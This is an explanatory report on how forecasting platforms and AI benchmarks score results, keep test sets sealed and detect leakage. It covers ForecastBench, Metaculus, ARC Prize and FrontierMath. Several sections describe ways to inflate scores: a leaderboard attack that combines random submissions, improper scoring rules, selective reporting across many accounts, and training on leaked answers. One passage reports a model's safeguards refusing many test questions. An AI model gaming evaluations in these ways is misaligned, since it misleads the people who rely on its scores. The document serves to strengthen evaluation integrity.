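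*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests with later results for 888 trading strategies developed on Quantopian, an online platform for writing and testing them. LeCompte, in *In-sample vs. Out-of-sample Performance of 888 Trading Strategies*, reports that individual backtest measures explained only 1–2% of the variation in later performance. But the later period lasted only nine months, from June 2015 to February 2016. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated over so short a period has a standard error of more than 1, so even excellent backtests would have predicted these results poorly.

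There is less evidence for language models. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, the rank correlation between a model's guesses and actual price moves fell to 0.25 after its training cutoff, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.55. Zhang and Stadie's argument suggests that some of this fall could be due to outdated knowledge instead of leakage. Paleka and colleagues say they have no proof that fixing the flaws they found would lower the published scores. They accept backtests for quick feedback during development, but recommend that developers ideally test the final system by having it trade live on prediction markets for profit.

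## How do forecasting platforms keep and score their records?

Forecasting platforms run live tests for many forecasters at once. They set the questions, record each forecast before the outcome and score everyone by the same rule. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open are websites where anyone can forecast world events. Forecast hubs collect predictions about epidemics from research teams, and ForecastBench compares AI systems. Readers have to trust the platform's log instead of each forecaster's own.

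### Who sets the question and decides the answer

Metaculus users can propose questions, and moderators review them before they open. Good Judgment Open's staff write its questions. The site belongs to Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. On both sites, staff judge the outcomes, and users who disagree can ask them to reconsider.

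Metaculus can annul a question if its wording is ambiguous, and the question then doesn't count toward anyone's score. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasters, estimates that this happens to roughly 8% of Metaculus questions. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, reports that staff annulled a similar share, 30 of 327 questions, in the site's spring 2026 tournament for AI systems. Metaculus had entered 65 of its own bots in that tournament, so the other entrants had to trust it to annul questions impartially.

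### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters can get their best average score only by reporting the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of an improper rule, in which the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest forecast of 17% scores 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% scores 0.80.

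The Brier score is proper. For a forecast f and an outcome o, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, it is (f − o)². If a forecaster believes the probability is q but reports f, the expected score is

q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² = (f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The reported probability f affects only the first term, which is zero when f = q. Reporting a probability 15 percentage points too high or too low therefore worsens the score by 0.0225 on average. The documentation for scoringutils, a software package for scoring forecasts, includes a simulation of a million events that each have a 70% probability. Forecasts of 85% and 55% scored 0.0224 and 0.0226 worse, respectively, than forecasts of 70%.

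The logarithmic score is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is also proper, but it punishes overconfidence more. In the same example, a forecast of 85% costs 0.072 on average and a forecast of 55% costs 0.047. Here are both scores for three forecasts, with lower numbers being better:

| Forecast | Outcome | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
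| 90% yes | Yes | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 60% yes | No | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| 99% yes | No | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| Average | | 0.45 | 1.88 |

Someone who said 50% every time would have averaged 0.25 on the Brier score and 0.69 on the log score, so one very confident mistake left this forecaster with a worse record than that. Had the third forecast been 99.9%, its Brier score would hardly have changed, but its log score would have risen to 6.91. Metaculus uses log scores because it wants to forecast unlikely but consequential events, where the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters. It leaves out the minus sign, so higher scores are better there, and it limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% because a forecast of 0% would receive an infinite penalty if the event happened.

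Companies often advertise calibration instead. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they give a 30% chance happen. But this takes no skill if the forecaster knows how often such events happen. Suppose 30 of 100 questions resolve "yes". Someone who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 questions, of which 24 resolve "yes", and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 do. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better score, 0.15, because the forecasts help distinguish the events that happen from those that don't.

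### Forecasts that change

Metaculus stores every forecast with its exact time, and a forecast stands until the user changes it. The site then averages the score over the whole time the question was open. Its Baseline score for a yes-or-no question is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), which gives 0 for a forecast of 50% and 100 for a perfect one. The *Scores FAQ* works through a question that is open for five days and resolves "yes":

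| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | None | 40% | 70% | 70% (unchanged) | 80% |
| Score | 0 | −32 | +49 | +49 | +68 |

The average is +27. Because the first day counts as 0, somebody who expects to beat a coin toss should start early.

Metaculus uses another rule for questions that can resolve early. For example, a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030 can resolve "yes" at any time but "no" only at the end. If Metaculus averaged scores only over the days before the resolution, users could gain by forecasting close to 100% at first and lowering the number later, whatever they believed. It therefore scores the days between an early resolution and the planned closing date as 0, so a forecaster who was right can still get a small score.

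Good Judgment Open compares each forecaster's Brier score with the community's average. According to *Scoring Rules*, an Alignment Forum article, this encourages people to forecast only when they think they know more than the community. *Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts in Prediction Tournaments* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) also criticises the accuracy score used by the site's software for giving too little weight to how early a forecast was made.

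### Forecast hubs

Epidemic forecasters need a different system because they predict numbers for many places every week. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention runs FluSight, where research teams forecast flu hospital admissions for each state. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst started a similar hub for COVID-19 in 2020.

Each team uploads a file by a weekly deadline to a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code. All the files have the same columns, including the place, the target, the number of weeks ahead and the predicted value. Teams typically give 23 quantiles for each forecast. If a team's 0.9 quantile is 500 admissions, the team thinks there is a 90% chance of 500 or fewer.

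Quantile forecasts need their own scoring rule. In their survey of forecasting agents, Xu and colleagues name pinball loss as a common one. For a 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 times the shortfall if the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 times the excess if it is below it. If the forecast is 500 admissions, the loss is 90 when 600 people are admitted and 10 when 400 are. Hubs average these losses over all the quantiles.

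Software checks each file's format and whether it arrived on time. The organisers combine the teams' forecasts into a weekly ensemble, which generally leaves out late files. Anyone who looks at the repository can also see when a team has missed a week. Contributors can falsify the dates inside a Git repository, but GitHub separately records when it received each upload, and other teams keep copies.

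Teams that skip weeks are hard to compare, since some weeks are much easier to forecast than others. Hub evaluators usually compare each pair of teams only on the forecasts that both made. They divide one team's average loss by the other's, repeat this for every pair, and take the geometric mean of each team's ratios.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark for AI systems. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe its original design in *ForecastBench*. The benchmark includes only questions whose answers are unknown at submission, so the outcomes can't leak in the ways Paleka and colleagues found in tests on past events.

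ForecastBench releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Each set originally had 1,000 questions and now has 500. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. Software writes the other half from regularly updated data, for example by asking whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. AI teams have 24 hours to respond, a limit meant to make answering by hand impractical. The software then checks for outcomes every night.

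A market question may stay open for years, so ForecastBench provisionally scores each forecast against the crowd's forecast from the previous day. Questions from data series have up to eight deadlines, between seven days and ten years ahead. ForecastBench takes their outcomes from the latest version of the data, not the first release, so a revision can change an old score.

Originally, a missing forecast counted as 50% on a data question, but on a market question the system received the crowd's forecast. A weak system could therefore have improved its score by skipping the market questions. Karger and colleagues conceded that this might seem too generous, but they didn't want systems to gain an advantage by copying the crowd's forecasts from the market websites. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line* that missing forecasts now count as 50% and that a model must answer 95% of the questions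 to appear on the leaderboard.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Forecasters can improve their raw scores by choosing easy questions. Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that even a 100% hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise.

ForecastBench subtracts the market price's Brier score from a forecaster's score on the same questions. Suppose forecaster A averages 0.06 and forecaster B averages 0.17, where lower is better. If the market price scored 0.05 on A's questions and 0.20 on B's, the adjusted scores are +0.01 for A and −0.03 for B. A did slightly worse than the market and B did better, even though A's original score was much lower.

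For data questions, which have no market price, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe a statistical model of the form

score = forecaster effect + question effect + error

The statistical model estimates both effects together from all the forecasts. It can compare two forecasters who answered no questions in common if other forecasters connect them through shared questions. For example, GPT-4.5 answered none of the superforecasters' questions, so its comparison with them relies entirely on AI models that connect them this way.

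Metaculus compares forecasters within each question. Its Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score (without the minus sign) and the average of everyone else's. If three people forecast 80%, 60% and 30% and the answer is "yes", their Peer scores are +63, +20 and −84. Before rounding, these always add up to zero. The disadvantage is that a Peer score depends on who else is forecasting, so +15 against bots in a tournament isn't the same achievement as +15 on the main site.

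In a simulation by the Forecasting Research Institute, the difficulty-adjusted score ranked forecasters more accurately than the alternatives. Dominus reports that its rank correlation with true ability was 0.91, compared with 0.81 for the Peer score and 0.64 for raw Brier scores. But subtracting the market's score is fair only if beating the market by a given amount is equally hard on every question. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so people who answer hard questions get a small advantage. Correcting for this hardly changed the superforecasters' result.

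ForecastBench displays its results as a Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100%. Always forecasting 50% gives an index of 50%. When a reader objected that the index isn't proper, the Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error. On a single question, the index is the same as the faulty rule in the die example. This doesn't affect the leaderboard ranking, because the institute averages the Brier scores before converting them.

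### AI systems against human forecasters

The newest results come from Metaculus. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, compares a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) with a team of the ten best bots out of 274. The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes" is 100 × ln(bots' forecast / Pros' forecast), so a negative score means the Pros did better.

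| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer interval is calculated from the published p-value of 0.935. On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The gap has almost disappeared, but the summer results are compatible with a lead of about 6 points for either side. Individually, four of the ten Pros beat every bot.

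The tournament's design guards against some common ways of inflating a score. In the spring, Metaculus chose the bot team using its results on questions the Pros didn't answer, then compared the teams on 99 other questions, so the bots' luck in qualifying couldn't carry over into the comparison. Metaculus also hid the Pros' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The difference between the best system, from the company Cassi AI, and the superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41. That system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

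However, the human scores came from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their data questions had resolved. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this argument, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

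In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster says that if enough AI systems enter, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Chance could explain a single winner. It is a less convincing explanation for the data questions, where 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, although some came from the same company. Data questions may suit machines better because they involve looking up figures and past frequencies.

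Neither AI systems nor human forecasters have clearly beaten the market. Dominus rescored 423,396 resolved market forecasts and compared 527 entries with the market prices that ForecastBench had given forecasters, which were ten days old by the deadline. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 entries did significantly worse than the market price and none did significantly better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to doing so.

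Showing the price also makes a model's score hard to interpret. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices in its instructions, and the model submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus calculates that ForecastBench's own models had a median Brier Index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price as the forecast would have scored 70.9.

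AI systems have led some contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on 20 August 2026 a bot led the Summer Metaculus Cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with one of the companies that build these systems. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions. The team comparisons support "equal" better than "beat". Alexander adds that researchers still need to find out how well this success carries over to other kinds of question, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

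### Who can check the platforms

A platform operator with access to the database could change a forecast or its date, and an outsider would need an earlier copy to notice. Independent archives can provide that copy. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) preserves forecasts from three AI companies, experts and Metaculus, with the date of each snapshot. It also distinguishes the date Metaculus recorded an outcome from the date of the event.

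ForecastBench and the epidemic hubs publish their forecast files, so anyone can rescore them. Good Judgment Open shows forecasts on its question pages, while researchers have to request detailed data from Metaculus.

Dominus's work shows why the full files are useful. The superforecasters' Brier Index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. It fell because the market questions in the pool had become harder, which changed the conversion to the index. A reader comparing two screenshots of the leaderboard would have thought the superforecasters had got worse.

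Public files don't show who is behind each entry. ForecastBench accepts anonymous submissions and several versions from one team, so a company could advertise its best system without disclosing the others. Platforms can forbid duplicate accounts, but they can enforce the rule only against those they detect.

Questions that resolve quickly also dominate the results. Metaculus's tournaments use questions that resolve within a few months. ForecastBench includes longer-range questions, but its first three-year forecasts, from July 2024, won't come due until July 2027, so even its oldest results show little about forecasting several years ahead. Among questions about whether something will happen by a distant date, the ones that resolve early are mostly those where the event happened, so a system that exaggerates the chance of change may look good until the rest resolve.

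### Money at stake

In a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 36 cents implies a probability of roughly 36%. Profit is a stricter test than a Brier score in one respect, because someone who copies the market price can get a respectable Brier score but can't expect to make money. Trading records are also harder to invent than a private log, since the exchange holds a copy, and Polymarket's trades settle on a public blockchain.

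Disputes over outcomes are more serious when money is at stake. Kalshi, a US exchange, decides the outcomes of its own contracts. Polymarket has left disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who may have bet on the question.

Betting real money doesn't prevent selective reporting either. Someone could copy the stockbroker's trick with 1,024 accounts holding $1 each. After ten even bets, one account would have $1,024 and a perfect record, and the scheme would cost only the fees. Alexander mentions that the AI company Preseen claimed to have multiplied its seed money on Kalshi by 100,000. To judge a claim like that, an investor would need to see the deposits, withdrawals and trades of every account the company had used.

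Numerai, a hedge fund, gives outside data scientists disguised market data and collects their models' share-price predictions before the returns are known. Participants can stake Numerai's cryptocurrency on a model, and the fund adds to the stake or destroys part of it depending on how the model later performs. This discourages people from staking heavily on models they don't believe in, but it doesn't stop one person from entering many models with small stakes and showing only the best.

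## How is a test set kept sealed, and how often can it be used?

Most performance claims concern cases that already have answers, such as old X-rays or exam questions, so somebody has to keep those answers from the developers. Forecasting platforms don't have this problem, because nobody knows the answers to their questions yet. Few test sets stay fully sealed until the developers freeze the model, and even a well-protected one becomes less reliable with repeated use, because every score gives developers a little information about it.

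### Public questions with hidden answers

The weakest design in common use hides only the answers. In a typical machine-learning competition, as *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes it, entrants download the test questions, run their models on their own computers and upload their answers. The organiser compares these with the correct answers and never sees the models.

An entrant could therefore answer the questions by hand or find the answers elsewhere, and the score would look like any other. To catch this, the organiser can ask for the winner's code and run it on questions the winner has never seen.

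### Kaggle's two leaderboards

Kaggle splits the hidden answers into a public part, used to score entrants during the contest, and a private part, used for the final ranking. In a contest on predicting photo quality, the public part had 3,600 cases and the private part had 8,400.

An entrant who tunes a model to the public score usually drops in the rankings when the private scores appear. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a particle-physics contest with almost 2,000 participants in which Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. The team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and a graph of its public results has a sharp peak that is missing from the private ones.

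Such falls seem to be unusual. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) found that public and private scores generally move in parallel, which fits the earlier finding of little overfitting across more than a hundred Kaggle contests. *MS MARCO* (2021), a study of a leaderboard for search systems, retested the entries on private queries. The public leader came third or fourth on average, depending on the metric, but with only 45 private queries, this is weak evidence of overfitting.

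The split doesn't reveal a stolen answer key, because the key would raise both scores. It also doesn't stop someone with ten accounts from getting ten times as much feedback, although contest rules typically forbid multiple accounts.

### Testing through the developer's interface

Companies that sell language models rarely give evaluators a copy, so an evaluator usually has to send the test questions to the company's servers, where the company could store them.

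The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, tests commercial models this way on its ARC-AGI puzzles. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 puzzles for the second version, ARC-AGI-2. Scores on the private set decide a Kaggle contest. The foundation calls the other set "semi-private" because it sends those puzzles to outside companies.

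ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires these companies to agree not to retain the data, but acknowledges that some puzzles may leak over time. A company that broke the agreement could train its next model on the puzzles. The foundation can't inspect the company's servers, so it looks for signs of leakage in the scores. Models may do better on the public puzzles because developers can train on them. If the gap between public and semi-private scores narrows, the semi-private puzzles may have leaked. But the gap also narrows when a model becomes good enough to solve nearly all the puzzles in both sets.

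Under its policy, the foundation accepts a new ARC-AGI-2 score from an outside entrant only if the public and semi-private results are within 3 percentage points of each other. This limit is strict for such a small test, because a score of 50% on 120 independent puzzles has a standard error of 4.6 points. An honest entry could easily fail by chance unless the two sets are very closely matched. If the foundation finds that an entrant has targeted its hidden puzzles, it can remove the result and ban them.

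The no-retention rule has already prevented a test. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic required all Claude Fable 5 users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, so ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on the model. Other evaluators had trouble telling which model they were testing, because Anthropic's safeguards refused some questions or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. When the evaluator Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5's score on the science test GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

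Hidden puzzles also share a format with public ones, so a model that has practised on many similar public puzzles can do well on the hidden ones without having seen them. Chollet and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's own numbering of the colours in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They take this as strong evidence that its training data included a lot of ARC material, but they couldn't tell how much this helped or whether it was deliberate.

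The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* raises the same possibility about the third version, ARC-AGI-3, whose format was public before Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5. On Witness, a private test of similar puzzle games, Opus 5 was only statistically tied with Fable 5. This suggests some of its gain on ARC-AGI-3 was specific to ARC, though the two tests may also measure different skills.

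### Software handed to the evaluator

In NIST's face recognition tests, companies submit their software and NIST runs it on photos the companies never receive. Truong, Wang and colleagues report in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that NIST often keeps the photos secret even after a test ends. An evaluator who controls the computer can disconnect it from the internet so the software can't send the photos to its maker.

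A company could still cheat by getting some of the photos from the organisation that supplied them. Its software would then do suspiciously well on those photos compared with new ones. A company could also submit a better version of its software than the one it sells. If the evaluator publishes the hash of the tested file, customers could detect this by comparing it with the hash of their own copy.

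AI companies are reluctant to hand over their models because a copy would be valuable to a competitor, but secure enclaves may let outsiders test a model without being able to copy it.

### Answers that nobody has published

The CASP contests (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) use new test proteins each time, so the organisers do not have to keep an old answer key secret. Every two years since 1994, the contests have tested how well teams can predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Laboratories that have recently worked out a protein's shape, or expect to soon, give the organisers the sequence and withhold the shape. The teams submit their predictions, and independent assessors compare them with the laboratories' results.

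Someone at a laboratory could still tell a team the answer, but the team would then do unusually well only on that laboratory's protein. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did so well on nearly all the proteins that the organisers wondered whether it had cheated. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, gave it a protein whose shape nobody knew, so nobody could have leaked it. His own group had tried to work out the shape for ten years, and the prediction allowed them to make sense of their X-ray data within half an hour.

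This is the strongest of these designs, but it works only in fields that keep producing new answers. Each set of proteins is also a valid test only for models developed before the laboratories publish the shapes.

### Proving that the test stayed the same

Developers also need protection from the evaluator, who could drop the questions that a favoured model got wrong or alter the answer key after seeing the results. The evaluator can rule this out by publishing a commitment before submissions open:

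1. The evaluator hashes each question and its answer together with a separate random value, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.
2. The evaluator publishes the root with a trusted timestamp, along with hashes of the scoring program and the rules for discarding faulty questions.
3. On retiring the set, the evaluator publishes the questions, answers and random values, and anyone can recompute the root.

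An evaluator who wants to keep using the set can reveal a few questions early. With 120 questions, proving that a revealed question belongs to the original set takes at most seven hashes. If the evaluator finds a wrong answer in the key, it should publish a new root, explain the correction and report scores on both versions.

The commitment should also cover the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best score on the same semi-private games was 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for preserving the model's reasoning between steps. ARC Prize publishes both scores, but an evaluator who chose between them after seeing the results could substantially change the model's ranking.

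Published rules also let outsiders notice exceptions. ARC Prize has a policy of limiting each semi-private run to $10,000, but each of the twelve GPT-6 Astra runs it reports cost more than $17,000.

A commitment can't show who saw the questions before the test. If the evaluator had given a copy to one developer, the published hashes would be the same.

### Who owned FrontierMath

Ownership became an issue for FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. OpenAI soon reported that its o3 model had achieved a record score on the set. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support around the same time, but only later explained who owned the problems and who could see them.

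Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* says that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a planned holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems didn't know that an AI company was paying for them, although the contract allowed Epoch AI to tell them that much.

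In the LessWrong discussion *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. OpenAI said it hadn't used them to guide o3's development. Outsiders couldn't check either statement, though both may well be true. OpenAI had an advantage over its rivals even without training on the problems, because its staff could see what kinds of mathematics the test covered.

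Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate. But he said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. *bruce's Shortform*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that this set didn't exist yet.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly. OpenAI would receive the questions for the 50 holdout problems but not the solutions. This is an improvement, but OpenAI could still pay mathematicians to solve them. The set is also small. If a model's true solve rate were 25% on both groups, the difference between its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250 would have a standard error of 6.7 points. The gap would have to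 exceed about 13 points to be convincing evidence of training on the solutions.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and found that several figures had changed. For example, the FrontierMath score listed for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had dropped from 87.8% to 78%. If OpenAI had published a dated record of each answer, readers could have seen what changed.

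Test organisers can accept funding from AI companies without giving them access to the sealed test set. ARC Prize said when it announced its verification programme that five AI labs were sponsoring ARC-AGI-3, but its policy gives sponsors no privileged access to the hidden puzzles.

### How many models can one set measure?

Suppose an evaluator tests k models that the developers fixed before seeing any scores. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its score on n independent items differs from its true accuracy by more than e:

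P(error > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2e²n)

The chance that this happens to at least one of the k models is at most k times as large. To keep it below d, the evaluator needs 2k exp(−2e²n) ≤ d, which gives

n ≥ ln(2k/d) / (2e²)

The table uses an error of at most 2 percentage points (e = 0.02) with 95% probability (d = 0.05).

| Models fixed in advance | Items needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 4,600 |
| 100 | about 10,400 |
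| 10,000 | about 16,100 |
| 1,000,000 | about 21,900 |

As long as the scores don't influence which models are tested later, testing a hundred times as many models therefore takes only about 5,800 more items. The formula is conservative because it holds for any true accuracy. For one model, the usual 95% margin of error would need at most about 2,400 items.

### Why reacting to scores is worse

The formula no longer applies once developers use past scores to choose the next model. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that needs no model.

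Suppose a contest has yes-or-no questions, 4,000 of which count towards the public score. An entrant submits 500 lists of random answers and keeps the roughly 250 that score above 50%. These lists average only about 50.6%, but the entrant combines their small advantages by taking the majority answer to each question. The resulting list will score about 58% on the public questions but only 50% on any others.

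If the entrant had fixed all 501 lists in advance, the formula would have guaranteed errors below 3.5 points with 95% probability. The attack produces an error of about 8 points, while picking the best of the 500 random lists would produce an error of about 2.4. Developers who tune a model to its test score do something similar, though less efficiently and usually without meaning to cheat.

### Revealing less about the test set

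*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a reusable holdout. Its program, Thresholdout, compares a model's training score with its score on the hidden data. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, such as 1 point, it returns the hidden score with random noise added. It also adds noise to the threshold.

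Suppose a lender's model scores 92% on the training data and 91.6% on the hidden data. Thresholdout returns 92%, so the lender learns only that the scores are close. If the next version scores 97% and 91%, Thresholdout might return 91.3%. This answer reveals more about the hidden data, so it uses up one unit of a fixed budget. Thresholdout stops answering when the budget runs out.

With enough hidden data, this method can check an enormous number of models as long as few of them overfit. But large neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so they could use up the budget quickly. The guarantee also holds if the program compares the hidden score with a score on another dataset instead of the training score, so a tester could use separate tuning data.

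Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler and suits public leaderboards. It publishes a new score only if the model beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats that best score. With a margin of 1 point, an entrant's score can improve at most about 100 times, however many models they submit. The attacker would therefore learn almost nothing from most of the random lists.

The mathematical guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. Blum and Hardt's formula requires more than 1.6 million test items to keep the error within 3 points over 1,000 submissions. The method did better in their experiments, where a version that sets its own margin limited the error from the attack to about what chance alone would produce. When they applied it to 1,785 real submissions from the photo contest, the rankings hardly changed, because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

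Later papers found limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts one entrant controls. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a weakness that causes severe overfitting when the test set is small, as it often is in fields such as medicine.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt old tests

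Developers spent almost a decade tuning image-recognition models on two public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To check how this tuning had affected results, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets that matched the originals as closely as they could, using the same image sources and labelling instructions. They collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model they tested did worse on the new images.

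| Test and model | Original | New | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 points |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 points |

Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's two error rates into three parts:

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

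L is the error rate, S and S′ are the old and new test sets, and D and D′ are the wider populations of images they came from. The first bracket is the effect of tuning to the old test set, the second is the difference in difficulty between the two populations, and the third is chance, which was too small to explain the drops.

The better models' scores dropped less on the new tests, and the ranking hardly changed. Each extra point on the old ImageNet test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one, and each extra point on CIFAR-10 to about 1.7. If tuning had caused the drops, newer models' scores should have dropped the most, because their developers had had longer to learn from the old scores. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were slightly harder. By choosing only the easiest images from their pool, they could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly.

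*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) explains how harder images got into the new ImageNet test set. The new set matched the old one on the share of workers who agreed with each image's label. But this share was an estimate, and some images seemed clear only because of which workers happened to judge them. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop in accuracy unexplained. Reuse may have caused some of that remainder, particularly if it inflated every model's score equally, which comparing old and new models wouldn't reveal.

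The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) discusses these results and a similar study of handwritten digits, which used "lost" test images that almost no researcher had worked with. It too emphasises that models that did better on the old tests also did better on the new ones. Blum and Hardt suggest that reuse does so little harm because researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats their last one are, in effect, already following the Ladder.

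### Why training on web text is different

In these studies, developers could learn about the test mainly from scores. A score on 10,000 yes-or-no questions can take 10,001 values, so it reveals at most about 13 bits. The answer key contains 10,000 bits, so even a perfect attack would need more than 750 scores to recover it. A language model trained on a web page containing the key can learn the whole key without its developer submitting a model for scoring.

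This kind of leak can also change how models rank. The ImageNet researchers all worked with the same test, and their models kept nearly the same order on new images. But language models train on different collections of text, so one may have trained on the answers while another hasn't. The formula for k models can't correct for this, because it assumes the scores are the only source of information about the test. The results for image models are therefore reassuring about language models only if the test has stayed off the web and out of the developers' stored prompts.

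### When to retire a set, and whether to publish it

ARC Prize releases a new version of its puzzles roughly once a year, partly because the semi-private sets may slowly leak. Tests can also become too easy before they leak. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the private ARC-AGI-2 set rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and that year GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the benchmark's semi-private games.

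Replacing a test set takes work. ARC Prize had about 500 people try the ARC-AGI-3 games before the launch to establish how quickly humans solve them. Scores on different sets also aren't comparable, and the ImageNet study shows that models can score about 11 points lower even on a careful copy. An evaluator can reduce this problem by testing the same models on the old and new sets before retiring the old one.

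Publishing a retired set lets outsiders check the original commitment, study where models fail, and find errors in the answer key that could otherwise go unnoticed for years. But publication puts the questions into future training data, so nobody can use them to compare later models with earlier ones. Some sets should stay sealed for other reasons, such as the privacy of the people in NIST's photos.

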